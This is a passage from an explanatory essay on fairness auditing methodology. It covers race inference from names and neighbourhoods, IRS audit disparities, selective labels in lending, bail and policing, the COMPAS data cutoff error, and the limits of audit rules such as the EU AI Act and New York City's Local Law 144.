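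Chen and colleagues then used about 17 million US mortgage applications that recorded race, and inferred race from the neighbourhood alone. Thresholding overstated the gaps in approval between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them. Stricter thresholds increased the overstatement and left more applicants without a label: 63% at a threshold of 90%, compared with 6.5% at 50%. Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that a low threshold is safer, because its smaller error came from two larger errors that happened to offset each other.

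McCartan and colleagues propose a different assumption, which is that among people of the same race in the same place, the outcome is unrelated to surname. Suppose two surnames are equally common in a neighbourhood. People with one surname are 80% group B and have a wrongful rejection rate of 14%, and people with the other are 20% group B and have a rate of 11%. If a and b are the two groups' rates,

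0.8b + 0.2a = 14%

0.2b + 0.8a = 11%

The solution is b = 15% and a = 10%, a gap of 5 points. Weighting would give a gap of only 1.8 points. With thousands of surnames, the equations no longer have an exact solution, so McCartan and colleagues fit a statistical model.

In the North Carolina data, Black voters were 54.6 percentage points more likely than White voters to register as Democrats. The estimated gap was 24.1 points with weighting, 32.5 with thresholding and 48.5 with the new method. The new assumption fails if decision-makers respond to the surname itself, or if surnames reveal a national origin that affects the outcome. Party registration is a favourable test for the method, since a surname probably adds little information about a voter's party once race and neighbourhood are known.

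Weighting can still work for auditing a computer program. McCartan and colleagues note that it gives the right answer if the inference of race uses all the information the program used. The agency could include everything its tool uses in that inference, then estimate the gap in acceptances by weighting. This might not work for wrongful rejections, which also depend on whether the applicant was eligible.

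### Race and tax audits in the United States

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, does not record taxpayers' race. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless estimates how often the IRS audits Black taxpayers compared with everyone else. The researchers used about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits of individual returns. For each return, they inferred the probability that the main taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood (typically 600 to 3,000 people), or from whichever of these details were available.

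They made two estimates. One was the weighting estimate. The other, which they call linear, fits a straight line to audit rates as the probability of being Black rises, and reads off the difference between a probability of 0 and a probability of 1. Suppose there are two neighbourhoods of equal size, one 20% Black and one 80% Black, with these audit rates:

| | 20% Black | 80% Black | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
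| Black taxpayers | 3% | 4% | 3.8% |
| Other taxpayers | 1% | 2% | 1.2% |
| Everyone | 1.4% | 3.6% | 2.5% |

The true gap is 2.6 points. Weighting gives 1.3 points, which is too low because it treats neighbours of different races as equally likely to be audited, when Black taxpayers are more likely to be. The linear estimate is (3.6 − 1.4)/(0.8 − 0.2), or 3.7 points, which is too high because it attributes the whole difference between the neighbourhoods to race, although taxpayers of either race face more audits in the second neighbourhood.

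The truth lies between the estimates if two conditions hold. Among taxpayers with the same inferred probability, Black taxpayers must on average face more audits. Among taxpayers of the same race, audits must on average become more common as the inferred probability rises. In symbols, let Y be 1 for an audited return, B be 1 for a Black taxpayer, and b be the inferred probability. If the probabilities are accurate, then in a large sample

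weighting estimate = true gap − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

linear estimate = true gap + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

When both average covariances are positive, weighting gives a lower bound and the line gives an upper bound. When both are negative, weighting gives the upper bound and the line gives the lower. When their signs differ, both estimates are too high or both are too low.

Government economists matched about 2.5 million tax records to North Carolina's voter file, which records self-reported race. Both covariances were positive for taxpayers overall, and weighting the sample to resemble the country did not change this. Matches in six other states gave similar results.

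The IRS audited Black taxpayers at a rate 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points higher than other taxpayers, or 2.9 to 4.7 times as often. The version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* (2025) reports the same ratios. The worst-case bounds of Kallus and colleagues could not show which group was audited more in these data, so the finding that Black taxpayers were audited more depends on the two conditions.

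Many of the audits concerned the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim it, and the IRS audits claimants more than other people, but this accounted for only about a fifth of the disparity in the main breakdown. Even among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as other claimants. The gap among people who did not claim the credit was much smaller, an estimated 0.10 to 0.18 percentage points, though the North Carolina check did not establish the upper figure for this group.

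Among claimants who underreported similar amounts of tax, Black taxpayers still faced more audits, so underreporting does not fully explain the disparity. Ordinary audits cannot establish this by themselves, because the IRS learns what people owe only from the returns it chooses to examine. Elzayn and colleagues also used nearly 72,000 audits from 2010 to 2014 in which the IRS had selected returns at random and checked them almost line by line.

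They also used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing the same share of claimants, about 1.45%. The table uses the weighting estimate.

| Returns to audit | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS choices | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest true underreporting of tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest predicted underreporting of tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
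| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |

If the IRS had pursued the largest sums of unpaid tax, it would have audited Black claimants less often than others. Those sums came mostly from people who hid business income, who were disproportionately not Black. Looking for overclaimed credits instead finds mistakes about which children a taxpayer may claim, and Black claimants made these mistakes more often. Elzayn and colleagues conclude that the choice of what to look for explains much of the disparity. They could only simulate the actual selection rules, which are confidential, but a model trained to predict overclaims came close to the real audit rates.

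A separate study suggests that using inferred race understates some tax disparities. *Statistical Bias In Racial and Ethnic Disparity Estimates Using Bayesian Estimation* (Derby, Dowd and Mortenson, 2025) linked tax data to recorded race and found that Bayesian estimation overstates the probability that non-White people are White. Weighting by these probabilities made differences in the Earned Income Tax Credit between White and non-White taxpayers look too small.

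### Broad and changing categories

Accurate labels can still hide a disparity if the categories are too broad. The tax study counted Hispanic and multiracial people as non-Black, so it cannot show whether the IRS audits either group unusually often. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) cites research by Movva and colleagues on models that predict patients' medical risks. The models' performance often varied more within four broad ethnic groups than between them.

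*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) searched the data for groups that a medical AI system served badly. In 11 of the 15 groups the search found, the system's accuracy differed significantly from its accuracy for everyone else, compared with 8 of 17 groups defined by recorded categories. Accuracy in the discovered groups ranged from 61% to 92%, although some of this spread may reflect how common the disease was in each group.

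Categories also change. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022) traces "Asian Pacific Islander" to a political movement of the late 1960s that sought to unite different communities. A 1997 US mandate split it into "Asian" and "Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander", but many analysts still combine them. Suppose the combined group is 90% Asian, with a wrongful rejection rate of 10%, and 10% Pacific Islander, with a rate of 20%. An auditor who compares the old combined rate of 11% with the new Asian rate of 10% will see an improvement, although neither group's rate has changed. The auditor has to merge the new categories to compare them with the old records, because the old records can't be split.

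Narrower categories contain fewer people and may be harder to infer. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* used only groups with at least 300 people and 30 examples of each outcome, which excludes some of the smallest communities. *ℓBISG* (2026) infers narrower groups from separate lists of names, but warns that the method can perform poorly when the lists overlap more for some groups than for others.

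An agency could ask for detailed identities and combine them later when numbers are small, but it cannot recover detail it never collected. Broad categories can still be informative. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* cites work by Howell and Emerson in which a five-category measure of self-identified race was better at explaining inequality in income, housing and health.

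### Objections to collecting group data

Kallus and colleagues report that many patients are reluctant to reveal their race to health plans for fear of discrimination. The fear is reasonable, since an organisation that knows people's race can use it against them. This is one reason the law keeps lenders from asking. European law also restricts the use of such data.

Another objection is that a form or an algorithm may put people in a group they would not choose. Inferring group membership avoids having to ask people, but it makes this problem worse because they do not know which label they received and cannot correct it. In Xin and colleagues' data, only 20% of the voters the method placed in the "other" category belonged there. Such errors matter more when a penalty depends on the inferred labels. US regulators used inferred race in a case against the car lender Ally Bank that ended in a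 $98 million settlement, and critics questioned whether the method was reliable enough for that purpose.

The main reply is that without group data, disparities go undetected. The IRS did not use race to select returns for audit, but there was still a large racial disparity. An agency that leaves race out of a decision also lacks the information it needs to check the result.

The privacy objection is strongest against giving group data to decision-makers, which an audit does not require. In the tax study, Treasury economists matched names to voter records in a separate, secure environment and gave the other researchers anonymised results. The benefits agency could have an independent body hold applicants' answers and publish only group totals. This would not satisfy someone who objects to being classified at all, so answering should be voluntary, even though refusals leave gaps in the data.

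### Checking labels against self-reports

The most useful evidence is a random subsample of people who state their own group and whose outcomes the agency also knows. An overall accuracy figure for the labels is not enough, because the agency needs to know whether mislabelling is related to the outcome. To find out, it needs to take the people who say they belong to group B and compare the wrongful rejection rate of those labelled B with the rate of those labelled A, then do the same for group A. If the rates match within each self-reported group, mislabelling is unrelated to the outcome and the simple correction works. If they differ, the agency can estimate the disparity directly from the self-reports or use them to check the two conditions from the tax study.

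Inferred labels can make the subsample cheaper. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 eligible people belong to group B, and a method mislabels 5% of group A and 10% of group B. It would label 9,250 people as B, of whom 4,500 belong to the group. To find 500 members of group B, the agency would have to ask about 10,000 people chosen at random from the whole population, but only about 1,030 chosen at random from those labelled B. It must also ask some of the people labelled A, because the 500 members of group B mislabelled as A may fare differently from the rest of the group. It must then weight the answers to account for each person's chance of selection. The labels then affect only the cost and precision of the estimate, because the comparison uses people's own answers about their group.

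The subsample has to come from the target population, and refusals can bias it. The agency can follow up a random sample of the people who refuse, perhaps through the independent body, and report bounds for those who still decline.

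## Whether outcomes are recorded for the right people

A database can list every applicant with the correct group and still misrepresent a disparity if earlier decisions determined whose outcomes anyone checked. Suppose the benefits agency's caseworkers flag rejections that look doubtful, and supervisors reopen only the flagged files. The caseworkers flag 30% of the wrongful rejections in group A but only 15% of those in group B. The agency then identifies 2,400 of the 8,000 wrongly rejected people in group A and 450 of the 3,000 in group B. If it calculates the rate of wrongful rejection from only these people and the eligible applicants whom the tool accepted, it will get 3.2% for group A and 2.6% for group B, when the true rates are 10% and 15%.

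The gaps in this example arose because the agency's staff chose which files to send for review, not because anyone ignored a letter. Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. A "label" is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict.

### Outcomes that only some decisions reveal

A lender learns about repayment only from the people it lends to. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply. The lender approves 700 from group A, of whom 630 repay, and 400 from group B, of whom 380 repay. It approved group A more often, and *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that comparing approval rates doesn't require outcomes. But an auditor may want to know how often the lender approved people who would have repaid, and that depends on how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. If 60% of them would have in both groups, the lender approved 78%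 of such people in group A and 51% in group B. If only 10% of the refused applicants in group B would have repaid, the figure for group B is 86%, and group A is at a disadvantage instead.

Borrowers from group B repaid 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the other group. The lender may have held group B to a stricter standard, or group B may have included more applicants with very safe finances.

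Courts have the same difficulty with bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that if a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed another crime if released. Researchers can therefore check a risk score only on people whom judges released. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that checking only these people may overstate a model's accuracy where accuracy matters most, for example if the people denied bail would not have reoffended.

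According to *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), analysts can treat such outcomes as missing at random if the earlier decisions depended only on recorded information. This is a strong assumption about judges. For example, a judge might release a defendant because a relative in the courtroom has offered a place to stay, a fact that no database records.

Medical researchers have called this problem verification bias since at least 1983. It arises when only some patients receive the definitive test for a disease. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines it in models that predict heart attacks and related conditions from electrical recordings of the heart. Suppose 100 patients in each group have the disease, and doctors order the definitive test for 90 of them in group A but only 60 in group B. A diagnostic program flags 80% of the tested patients in both groups,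 so it looks equally good for both. If it flags half of the untested patients, it detects 77% of all cases in group A and 68% in group B.

### The choice of denominator

Decisions can also determine who enters the records. Suppose police have 1,000 encounters with each group, counting every time an officer sees someone, even if the officer lets them pass. In each group, 100 encounters are serious, and all 100 lead to stops. Police also stop 300 people from group B over minor matters. They use force in 30% of serious stops and 5% of minor ones.

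| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Serious stops | 100 | 100 |
| Minor stops | 0 | 300 |
| Uses of force | 30 | 45 |
| Force per stop | 30% | 11% |
| Force per encounter | 3% | 4.5% |

Police use force against group A almost three times as often as against group B when the rate is measured per stop, but per encounter they use it one and a half times as often against group B. The minor stops add 15 uses of force to group B's total but 300 stops to its denominator, which makes the police look gentler toward group B.

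If the records show how serious each stop was, an analyst can compare only the serious stops and find the same 30% rate of force in both groups. This correctly shows that officers treat the groups alike once they have stopped people for similar reasons, but that is a narrow finding. It leaves out the 15 people in group B who would not have experienced force if police had ignored minor matters there, as they did in group A.

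Counting encounters also has limits, because it treats where officers patrol as given. If police use force against 30 of group A's 15,000 residents (0.2%) and 45 of group B's 5,000 (0.9%), the rate per resident is 4.5 times as high for group B. An auditor who reports any of these figures should say which decisions it covers.

### What police records can show

Researchers have usually compared how often police use force in stops of different racial groups, adjusting for the recorded circumstances. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) argues that this understates discrimination if race affects whom officers stop. Adjusting for more circumstances would not solve the problem, because some of the people stopped would not have been stopped if they were white, and so would not have faced force.

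They correct for this with ρ, the share of the minority group's stops that officers would not have made if the person had been white. Averaged over the minority group's stops, the effect of race on force is

observed difference in force per stop + ρ × force per stop for the white group

In the example, with group A as the white group, ρ is 300/400, or 75%. The observed difference is −18.75 points, and adding 0.75 × 30 gives 3.75 points, which matches the 15 extra uses of force in 400 stops (3.75%).

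Their method relies on four assumptions:

- The records include every use of force.
- Officers never stop a white person in circumstances where they would let a minority person pass.
- Force is at least as likely in stops that officers would make whatever the person's race as in stops they make because of race.
- Once the analyst accounts for recorded circumstances, encounters with the two groups are alike.

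They applied the method to about 5 million pedestrian stops by New York police from 2003 to 2013. An analysis that assumed no discrimination in stopping would attribute 10% of the force against Black and Hispanic people to discrimination. Their corrected figure was 39%. They took their value of ρ from earlier research because the stop records fit almost any value. The article gives it as 32% for Black civilians. A later *Corrigendum* concerns the values of ρ behind one of the article's tables, which is another reason to treat the exact estimates with caution.

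In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020), Gaebler, Cai and colleagues defend the usual comparison for a different kind of decision, in which a prosecutor reads the file after an arrest and decides whether to bring charges. Officers may have discriminated in making arrests and even in writing their reports, but a researcher who sees everything the prosecutor saw can still compare similar files and isolate the prosecutor's own contribution.

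This requires a condition called subset ignorability. Among arrested people whose files look the same to the researcher, the race a prosecutor perceives must be unrelated to the decision the prosecutor would make if they perceived the person as Black, or as white. Each kind of case must also include people of both races, a condition called overlap. In simulations that met both conditions, the usual methods gave the right answer however biased the arrests were. When the researcher lacked the officers' reports, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 1% to 30% of the time.

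Gaebler and colleagues then studied 25,918 felony arrests in one US county. Prosecutors charged 51% of Black and 50% of white arrestees. After adjustment, the difference was −0.8 percentage points for Black arrestees relative to white arrestees, with an interval from −1.8 to 0.2. The researchers found limited evidence that race affected charging, but an unrecorded factor as influential as the alleged offence could have changed that conclusion. Disparities in arrests can also carry over into charges when prosecutors charge both groups at similar rates. In drug possession cases, prosecutors charged Black and white arrestees at nearly identical rates, yet 62% of the people they charged were Black, far above the Black share of the county's population.

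Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, reply that subset ignorability is implausible for police violence. The same officer decides whether to stop someone and whether to use force, and unrecorded suspicion can influence both decisions. If police stop white people for assault and minority people for assault or jaywalking, the two sets of stops are not comparable. Subset ignorability could then hold only if separate biases happened to cancel exactly. Gaebler and colleagues agree that discrimination is hard to measure when one officer makes both decisions, and they specifically mention the use of force.

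The two sides are therefore closer on police violence than their exchange suggests. But Knox and colleagues' conclusion that the usual comparison *understates* discrimination depends on their assumption about which stops are more violent. An online note, *bias both ways*, describes a hypothetical police department in which half the officers stop many people but seldom use force. The other half stop far fewer people but usually use force against the minorities they stop. Officers use force in 300 of 800 recorded stops of minorities and 60 of 600 recorded stops of other people, a gap of 27.5 points. The true effect of race on force, once police have stopped someone, is 25 points. The usual comparison therefore *overstates* discrimination here, and would still do so if the numbers changed slightly.

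How the agency divides decisions among caseworkers affects how reliably an auditor can compare groups. If one caseworker chooses which applicants to interview and another rules on eligibility from the written file alone, an auditor with the same files can study the second caseworker's decisions. If one caseworker does both and forms an impression that never reaches the file, the comparison is much less reliable.

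### The cutoff error in the COMPAS data

Analysts can also accidentally select people by outcome when preparing a dataset. ProPublica's data on the COMPAS risk scores contain a well-documented example. ProPublica collected arrest records up to the end of March 2016 and wanted to know who had reoffended within two years. Only people scored by 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of records.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had applied this cutoff only to people who did not reoffend. A defendant scored in October 2014, for example, had 18 months of records. ProPublica kept that defendant in the data if police arrested them again within those months, and dropped them if not. The file of 7,214 people therefore included 998 reoffenders who should not have been there. Removing them lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

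| | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend but scored as high-risk, Black defendants | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| Did not reoffend but scored as high-risk, white defendants | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| High-risk defendants who reoffended, Black | 63% | 55% |
| High-risk defendants who reoffended, white | 59% | 49% |

ProPublica's best-known finding still holds when the error is corrected. The false positive rate is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, so extra reoffenders cannot change it. The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom COMPAS scored as low-risk, could have changed but hardly did, because the extra reoffenders had much the same scores as the others. The error did inflate the reoffending rate among defendants scored as high-risk, the measure the makers of COMPAS preferred. Correcting it widens the difference between Black and white defendants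 on that measure from about 4 percentage points to 6.

Barenstein notes that researchers had used the file in many studies, and that even the score's makers missed the mistake when they rebutted ProPublica. The mistake was visible in a simple chart of when each defendant received a score, because everyone in the file scored after the cutoff had reoffended.

### When an audit can detect differential sampling bias

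If a developer trains a model on records that contain too many bad outcomes for one group, the model will probably learn to expect too many. Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models*, work out when an auditor can detect this. They define differential sampling bias as a factor Δ that multiplies the odds of an outcome in one subgroup's training records. If the true probability is p, the training data show

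Δp / (Δp + 1 − p)

If the true reoffending rate is 30% and Δ is 2, the recorded rate is 46%. Including too many or too few people from a subgroup does not count toward Δ, provided that similar people still have the same outcomes. ProPublica's cutoff error had a Δ of about 1.44 across the whole file, because it raised the number of two-year reoffenders from 2,253 to 3,251 without changing the number of people who did not reoffend.

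In Ravishankar and colleagues' analysis, the auditor uses a program called Bias Scan, which compares a model's predictions with actual outcomes in separate test data. It searches many combinations of characteristics and gives a high score to any subgroup whose risk the model overestimates. The researchers prove that with enough data the scan will detect any Δ above 1. Its detection threshold depends on how many combinations of characteristics the test data contain. By their formulas, with 100 combinations and a true rate of 30%, the expected score reaches the threshold at about 530 test records from the affected subgroup if Δ is 2, and at about 5,400 if Δ is 1.25, which makes the rate in the training data 35%.

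The proof assumes that the training data cover every kind of person in the test data and that nobody's outcome is certain in advance. The model must also be flexible enough to learn the distorted pattern. When they added a bias against white women to the COMPAS data, a simple model instead learned smaller biases against women and against white people. The scan located the right subgroup accurately only after they let the model treat white women as a separate category.

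The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the test data are unbiased. If the same faulty selection produced both the training and test data, the model predicts 46%, which matches the test data, and the scan finds nothing wrong. Ravishankar and colleagues split ProPublica's uncorrected file at random into training and test data, so the scan could not have found the cutoff error. This did not invalidate their experiment, which concerned only the bias they had added.

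In a second experiment, they had no unbiased police records to test against. They took 760,489 New York stops on suspicion of carrying a weapon and used, as a less biased comparison, the stops where the recorded circumstances implied at least a 10% chance of finding a weapon. These were 4.8% of the stops but produced 46% of the weapons. People who were neither Black nor Hispanic made up 23% of this subset, compared with 9% of all the stops. The subset still reflects where officers chose to patrol, so the scan could measure bias only relative to a policy of making just these stops.

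### Finding out about the unseen cases

Random review is the most reliable remedy when the outcome exists whether or not anyone checks it. A rejection is right or wrong before a supervisor opens the file, just as a patient has a disease before the test. Suppose the agency has 28,000 unflagged rejections in group A and 8,500 in group B. Supervisors review a random 400 from each group and find 80 wrongful rejections in group A and 120 in group B, or 20% and 30%. Applying those rates to all the unflagged rejections gives an estimated 5,600 and 2,550 wrongful rejections. Adding those already found in the flagged files brings the totals to 8,000 and 3,000, and the overall rates to 10% and 15%. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 3 to 7 percentage points. So 800 reviews are enough to reverse the conclusion the agency would have drawn from thousands of flagged files. The US tax agency's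 random audits serve the same purpose.

Some outcomes occur only after a favourable decision. A lender has no repayment record for the applicants it refuses. To learn whether such applicants would repay, it would have to approve some of them at random and accept the losses. A court could not reasonably release dangerous defendants to collect similar data.

Outside data can sometimes supply the missing denominator. Knox and colleagues suggest using traffic cameras or officers' body cameras to count encounters that did not lead to stops. Zhao and others have found a way to manage with less. Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, show that the ratio of force per encounter is

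ratio of force per stop × (ratio of stops / ratio of encounters)

where each ratio is group B's figure divided by group A's. In the example this is 0.375 × (4/1), or 1.5. The formula needs only the relative number of encounters, and it drops Knox and colleagues' assumptions about which stops are discriminatory and which are more violent. Applying it to the New York records, Zhao and colleagues concluded that the usual comparison may understate the effect of race on the risk of police violence by a factor of 10 or more.

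That result depends heavily on the outside data. Knox and colleagues had no count of encounters, so they relied on substitutes, including a survey of residents. With the resident numbers given earlier, the formula would give 4.5 instead of 1.5. They distrust such substitutes because police often stop people who live elsewhere. *New Data Fill Long-Standing Gaps in the Study of Policing* (Knox and Mummolo, 2025) discusses some better sources that may become available.

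If neither remedy is available, the auditor has to make assumptions about the people whose outcomes are missing, and state them. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* describes one option, which is to train a model to predict the missing outcomes and use its predictions to calculate the disparity. This gives a single figure, but a model trained on accepted people may be wrong about rejected ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* discusses research that instead derives bounds on a model's performance under different assumptions about how people were selected.

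Bounds can be informative even when the assumptions are loose. In the lending example, suppose the auditor assumes that at least half of the refused applicants in each group would have repaid, but at a rate no higher than that of the group's borrowers. The lender then approved between 70% and 81% of the creditworthy applicants in group A and between 40% and 56% of those in group B, so the gap is at least 14 points. This conclusion depends mainly on the assumption that at least half would have repaid. The lender could test it by lending to a limited number of randomly chosen refused applicants, or by checking whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, although those who found another lender may have been more likely to repay.

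## What a fairness audit can claim about a population

An auditor can deal well with people missing from the data, wrong labels and unobserved outcomes and still publish a claim about the wrong population. The laws that call for fairness audits do little to prevent this.

### What the rules ask for

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 covers tools like the benefits agency's, because it classifies systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits as high-risk. Developers must train and test these systems on data that are relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, and as complete and free of errors as possible. The data must also have statistical properties suited to the groups the system will be used on. This wording is closer to requiring data fit for a particular estimate than to requiring a miniature of the population,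 but the Act sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently".

An amendment to the AI Act in July 2026 added Article 4a, which covers using sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias. Article 10(5) had previously let providers of high-risk systems use such data when strictly necessary for that purpose. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, shows a reference to Article 10(5) replaced by one to Article 4a. The amendment also postponed the duties on high-risk systems, most of which were due to apply from August 2026.

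New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined them within the past year. As Tomar (2025) explains in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, the published audit must give impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these, as well as the number of people whose group is unknown. The impact ratios do not compare error rates between groups.

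The city's rules also let an employer rely on an audit of a wider population than its own applicants. An auditor may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and an employer can use the result if it contributed data or has never used the tool before. Suppose ten employers of equal size share a tool. At nine of them it selects 50% of both groups, and at the tenth it selects 50% of group A and 25% of group B. The pooled rates are 50% and 47.5%, so the tenth employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.95 even though its own ratio is 0.5.

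Auditors may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, provided they explain why and publish its size and selection rate. A percentage is a poor guide to whether a group is large enough to study, since 1.9% of 100,000 applicants is 1,900 people, while 5% of 400 is 20.

Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department's count was therefore a poor measure of violations, just as the agency's flagged files were a poor measure of wrongful rejections.

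### Complying with a standard

Even a fully compliant audit may contain little evidence about the cases that matter. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines audits of probabilistic genotyping software, which estimates how strongly DNA from a crime scene points to a particular person. A US forensic laboratory has to test the software before using it in criminal cases, partly to establish an operational range, the kinds of sample on which the software performs acceptably. The range depends on factors such as how many people's DNA is in the sample and how much DNA there is. It defines the population of samples to which the laboratory's claim applies.

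Jin and colleagues compared five published audits with the national standard ASB 018 and concluded that all five could count as compliant. Yet the standard's developers wanted laboratories to restrict the software's use where tests revealed failures. The five laboratories avoided describing errors as failures and set no such restrictions. They also left out details that an outsider would need to check their claims. The standard allowed this partly because it required laboratories to "address" or "consider" certain matters without specifying what they had to test.

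Judges have used both kinds of information. One federal court treated compliance with the relevant standards as a reason to admit the software's results. Two others excluded results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had established. They could do so only because the laboratory had stated that range. The benefits agency could help an appeals tribunal in the same way by stating, for example, that its audit included nobody with income from abroad.

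### When the auditor guesses the population

Outside auditors often don't know who a system's users are. They invent or borrow test cases, submit them and compare the system's answers for different groups. In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) prove that the resulting error in the estimated disparity can be as large as the total variation distance between the assumed population and the true one. This distance is the largest difference between the shares of the two populations that fall into any one set of cases.

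The theorem establishes that such errors are possible, but an auditor who is wrong only about a characteristic that doesn't affect the system's decisions will still measure the disparity correctly. When one group is small, though, the error in the disparity can be larger than the distance between the assumed and actual populations. Suppose the agency's tool rejects everyone with a certain type of payslip, including 8,000 of the 80,000 eligible people in group A and 3,000 of the 20,000 in group B. An auditor who assumes that only 2,000 people in group B have such payslips is wrong about 1,000 people out of 100,000, a distance of 0.01. Group B's rate of wrongful rejection then appears to be 10% instead of 15%, and the 5-point gap between the groups disappears.

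Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also tried the experiment on US census survey data. They trained a model on Californians to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and compared how often it predicted this for men and for women. In California the gap was 1 percentage point. When they used people from another state, the estimate was wrong by 13 points on average. With data from any of six states, including Utah and Wyoming, an auditor would have concluded that the gap exceeded 20 points, the tolerance the researchers derived from the four-fifths rule. That tolerance is generous, since a gap of 20 points puts one group's rate at four-fifths of the other's only if the favoured group's rate is 100%. If that rate is 40%, the equivalent gap is 8 points.

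The Utah figure would be correct for a company that used the Californian model in Utah. It is wrong only as a claim about California, so the auditor needs information about the people the company uses the model on.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that a company being audited release a disguised copy of its records and its model's decisions. In the simplest version, a computer alters entries at random at a known rate. If each yes-or-no entry has a 25% chance of being flipped, and 40% of the released entries are "yes", the true share is (0.40 − 0.25)/0.5, or 30%. The alterations widen the margin of error, and the auditor still has to trust the company to start from genuine and complete records.

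In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other health coverage, and found that removing detail from individual records or anonymising them could greatly increase the error in comparisons between groups. A table of counts by group, decision and outcome is easier to protect, because adding or removing one person hardly changes it and a little random noise is enough. Such a table would give an auditor everything needed to check the agency's 5-point gap, but not to search for badly treated subgroups that the table doesn't list.

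### Thresholds that do not carry over between places

*A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) shows how a single cutoff for unfair disparity, which regulators might prefer, can go wrong when decisions vary by neighbourhood. The paper's measure compares pairs of people with similar qualifications, and the score rises when the person from an area with more members of the protected group gets the worse outcome. Some pairs will turn out this way by chance, so even a fair system scores above zero, by an amount that depends on who lives where.

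They simulated cities in which they knew whether the system was fair. They first set a threshold using fair cities whose outcomes did not cluster by area, then applied it to cities whose outcomes clustered for harmless reasons, such as local job markets. They also calculated a threshold for each city. To do this, they fitted a model of a fair system to the city's data, generated 499 sets of outcomes from the model, and found the score that only 5% of those sets exceeded. The table shows two cities they chose to illustrate the problem.

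| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Fair | Unfair |
| Observed score | 0.0468 | 0.0405 |
| Average score of a fair system in that city | 0.0455 | 0.0363 |
| City's own threshold | 0.0508 | 0.0396 |
| Verdict using the borrowed threshold, 0.0441 | Unfair | Fair |
| Verdict using the city's own threshold | Fair | Unfair |

Across about 500 fair cities with harmless clustering, the borrowed threshold wrongly flagged 21.0% when the audit used the true make-up of each area and people's true qualifications, and 9.2% when it had to estimate them. The cities' own thresholds reduced these rates to 6.2% and 3.4%, close to the intended 5%. With 1,600 residents per city instead of 800, the borrowed threshold still flagged 17.8% of fair cities when the audit had the true information.

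In the realistic version of the audit, the local thresholds reduced the share of unfair cities detected from 27.4% to 22.4%, so a city that passes may well be unfair. Using them also requires someone to decide how much clustering by area is legitimate, which cannot be determined from the outcomes. Jafta and colleagues want regulators to decide this before anyone sees the results.

A plain difference between two groups' rates is less vulnerable, because it averages zero over repeated samples when the true rates are equal. But auditors often report the size of a gap without its direction, and that size averages more than zero even when the true rates are equal. If the tool wrongly rejected 10% of both groups and the agency sampled 500 people from each, the reported gap would average about 1.5 percentage points.

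### Comparisons after a model update

This tendency to exaggerate small gaps can distort claims that an update has made a model fairer. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) considers audits that run the old and new models on the same people and subtract the old gap from the new one. Suppose the old model correctly identifies 50% of the qualified people in both groups, while the new one identifies 50% in one group and 55% in the other, so the gap has grown by 5 points. With samples of 2,000 and 500 qualified people, chance adds 2 points on average to the old model's gap and almost nothing to the new one's, so the audit will show an average increase of only about 3 points. Repeating the audit over ten periods makes the estimate less variable but doesn't reduce its bias.

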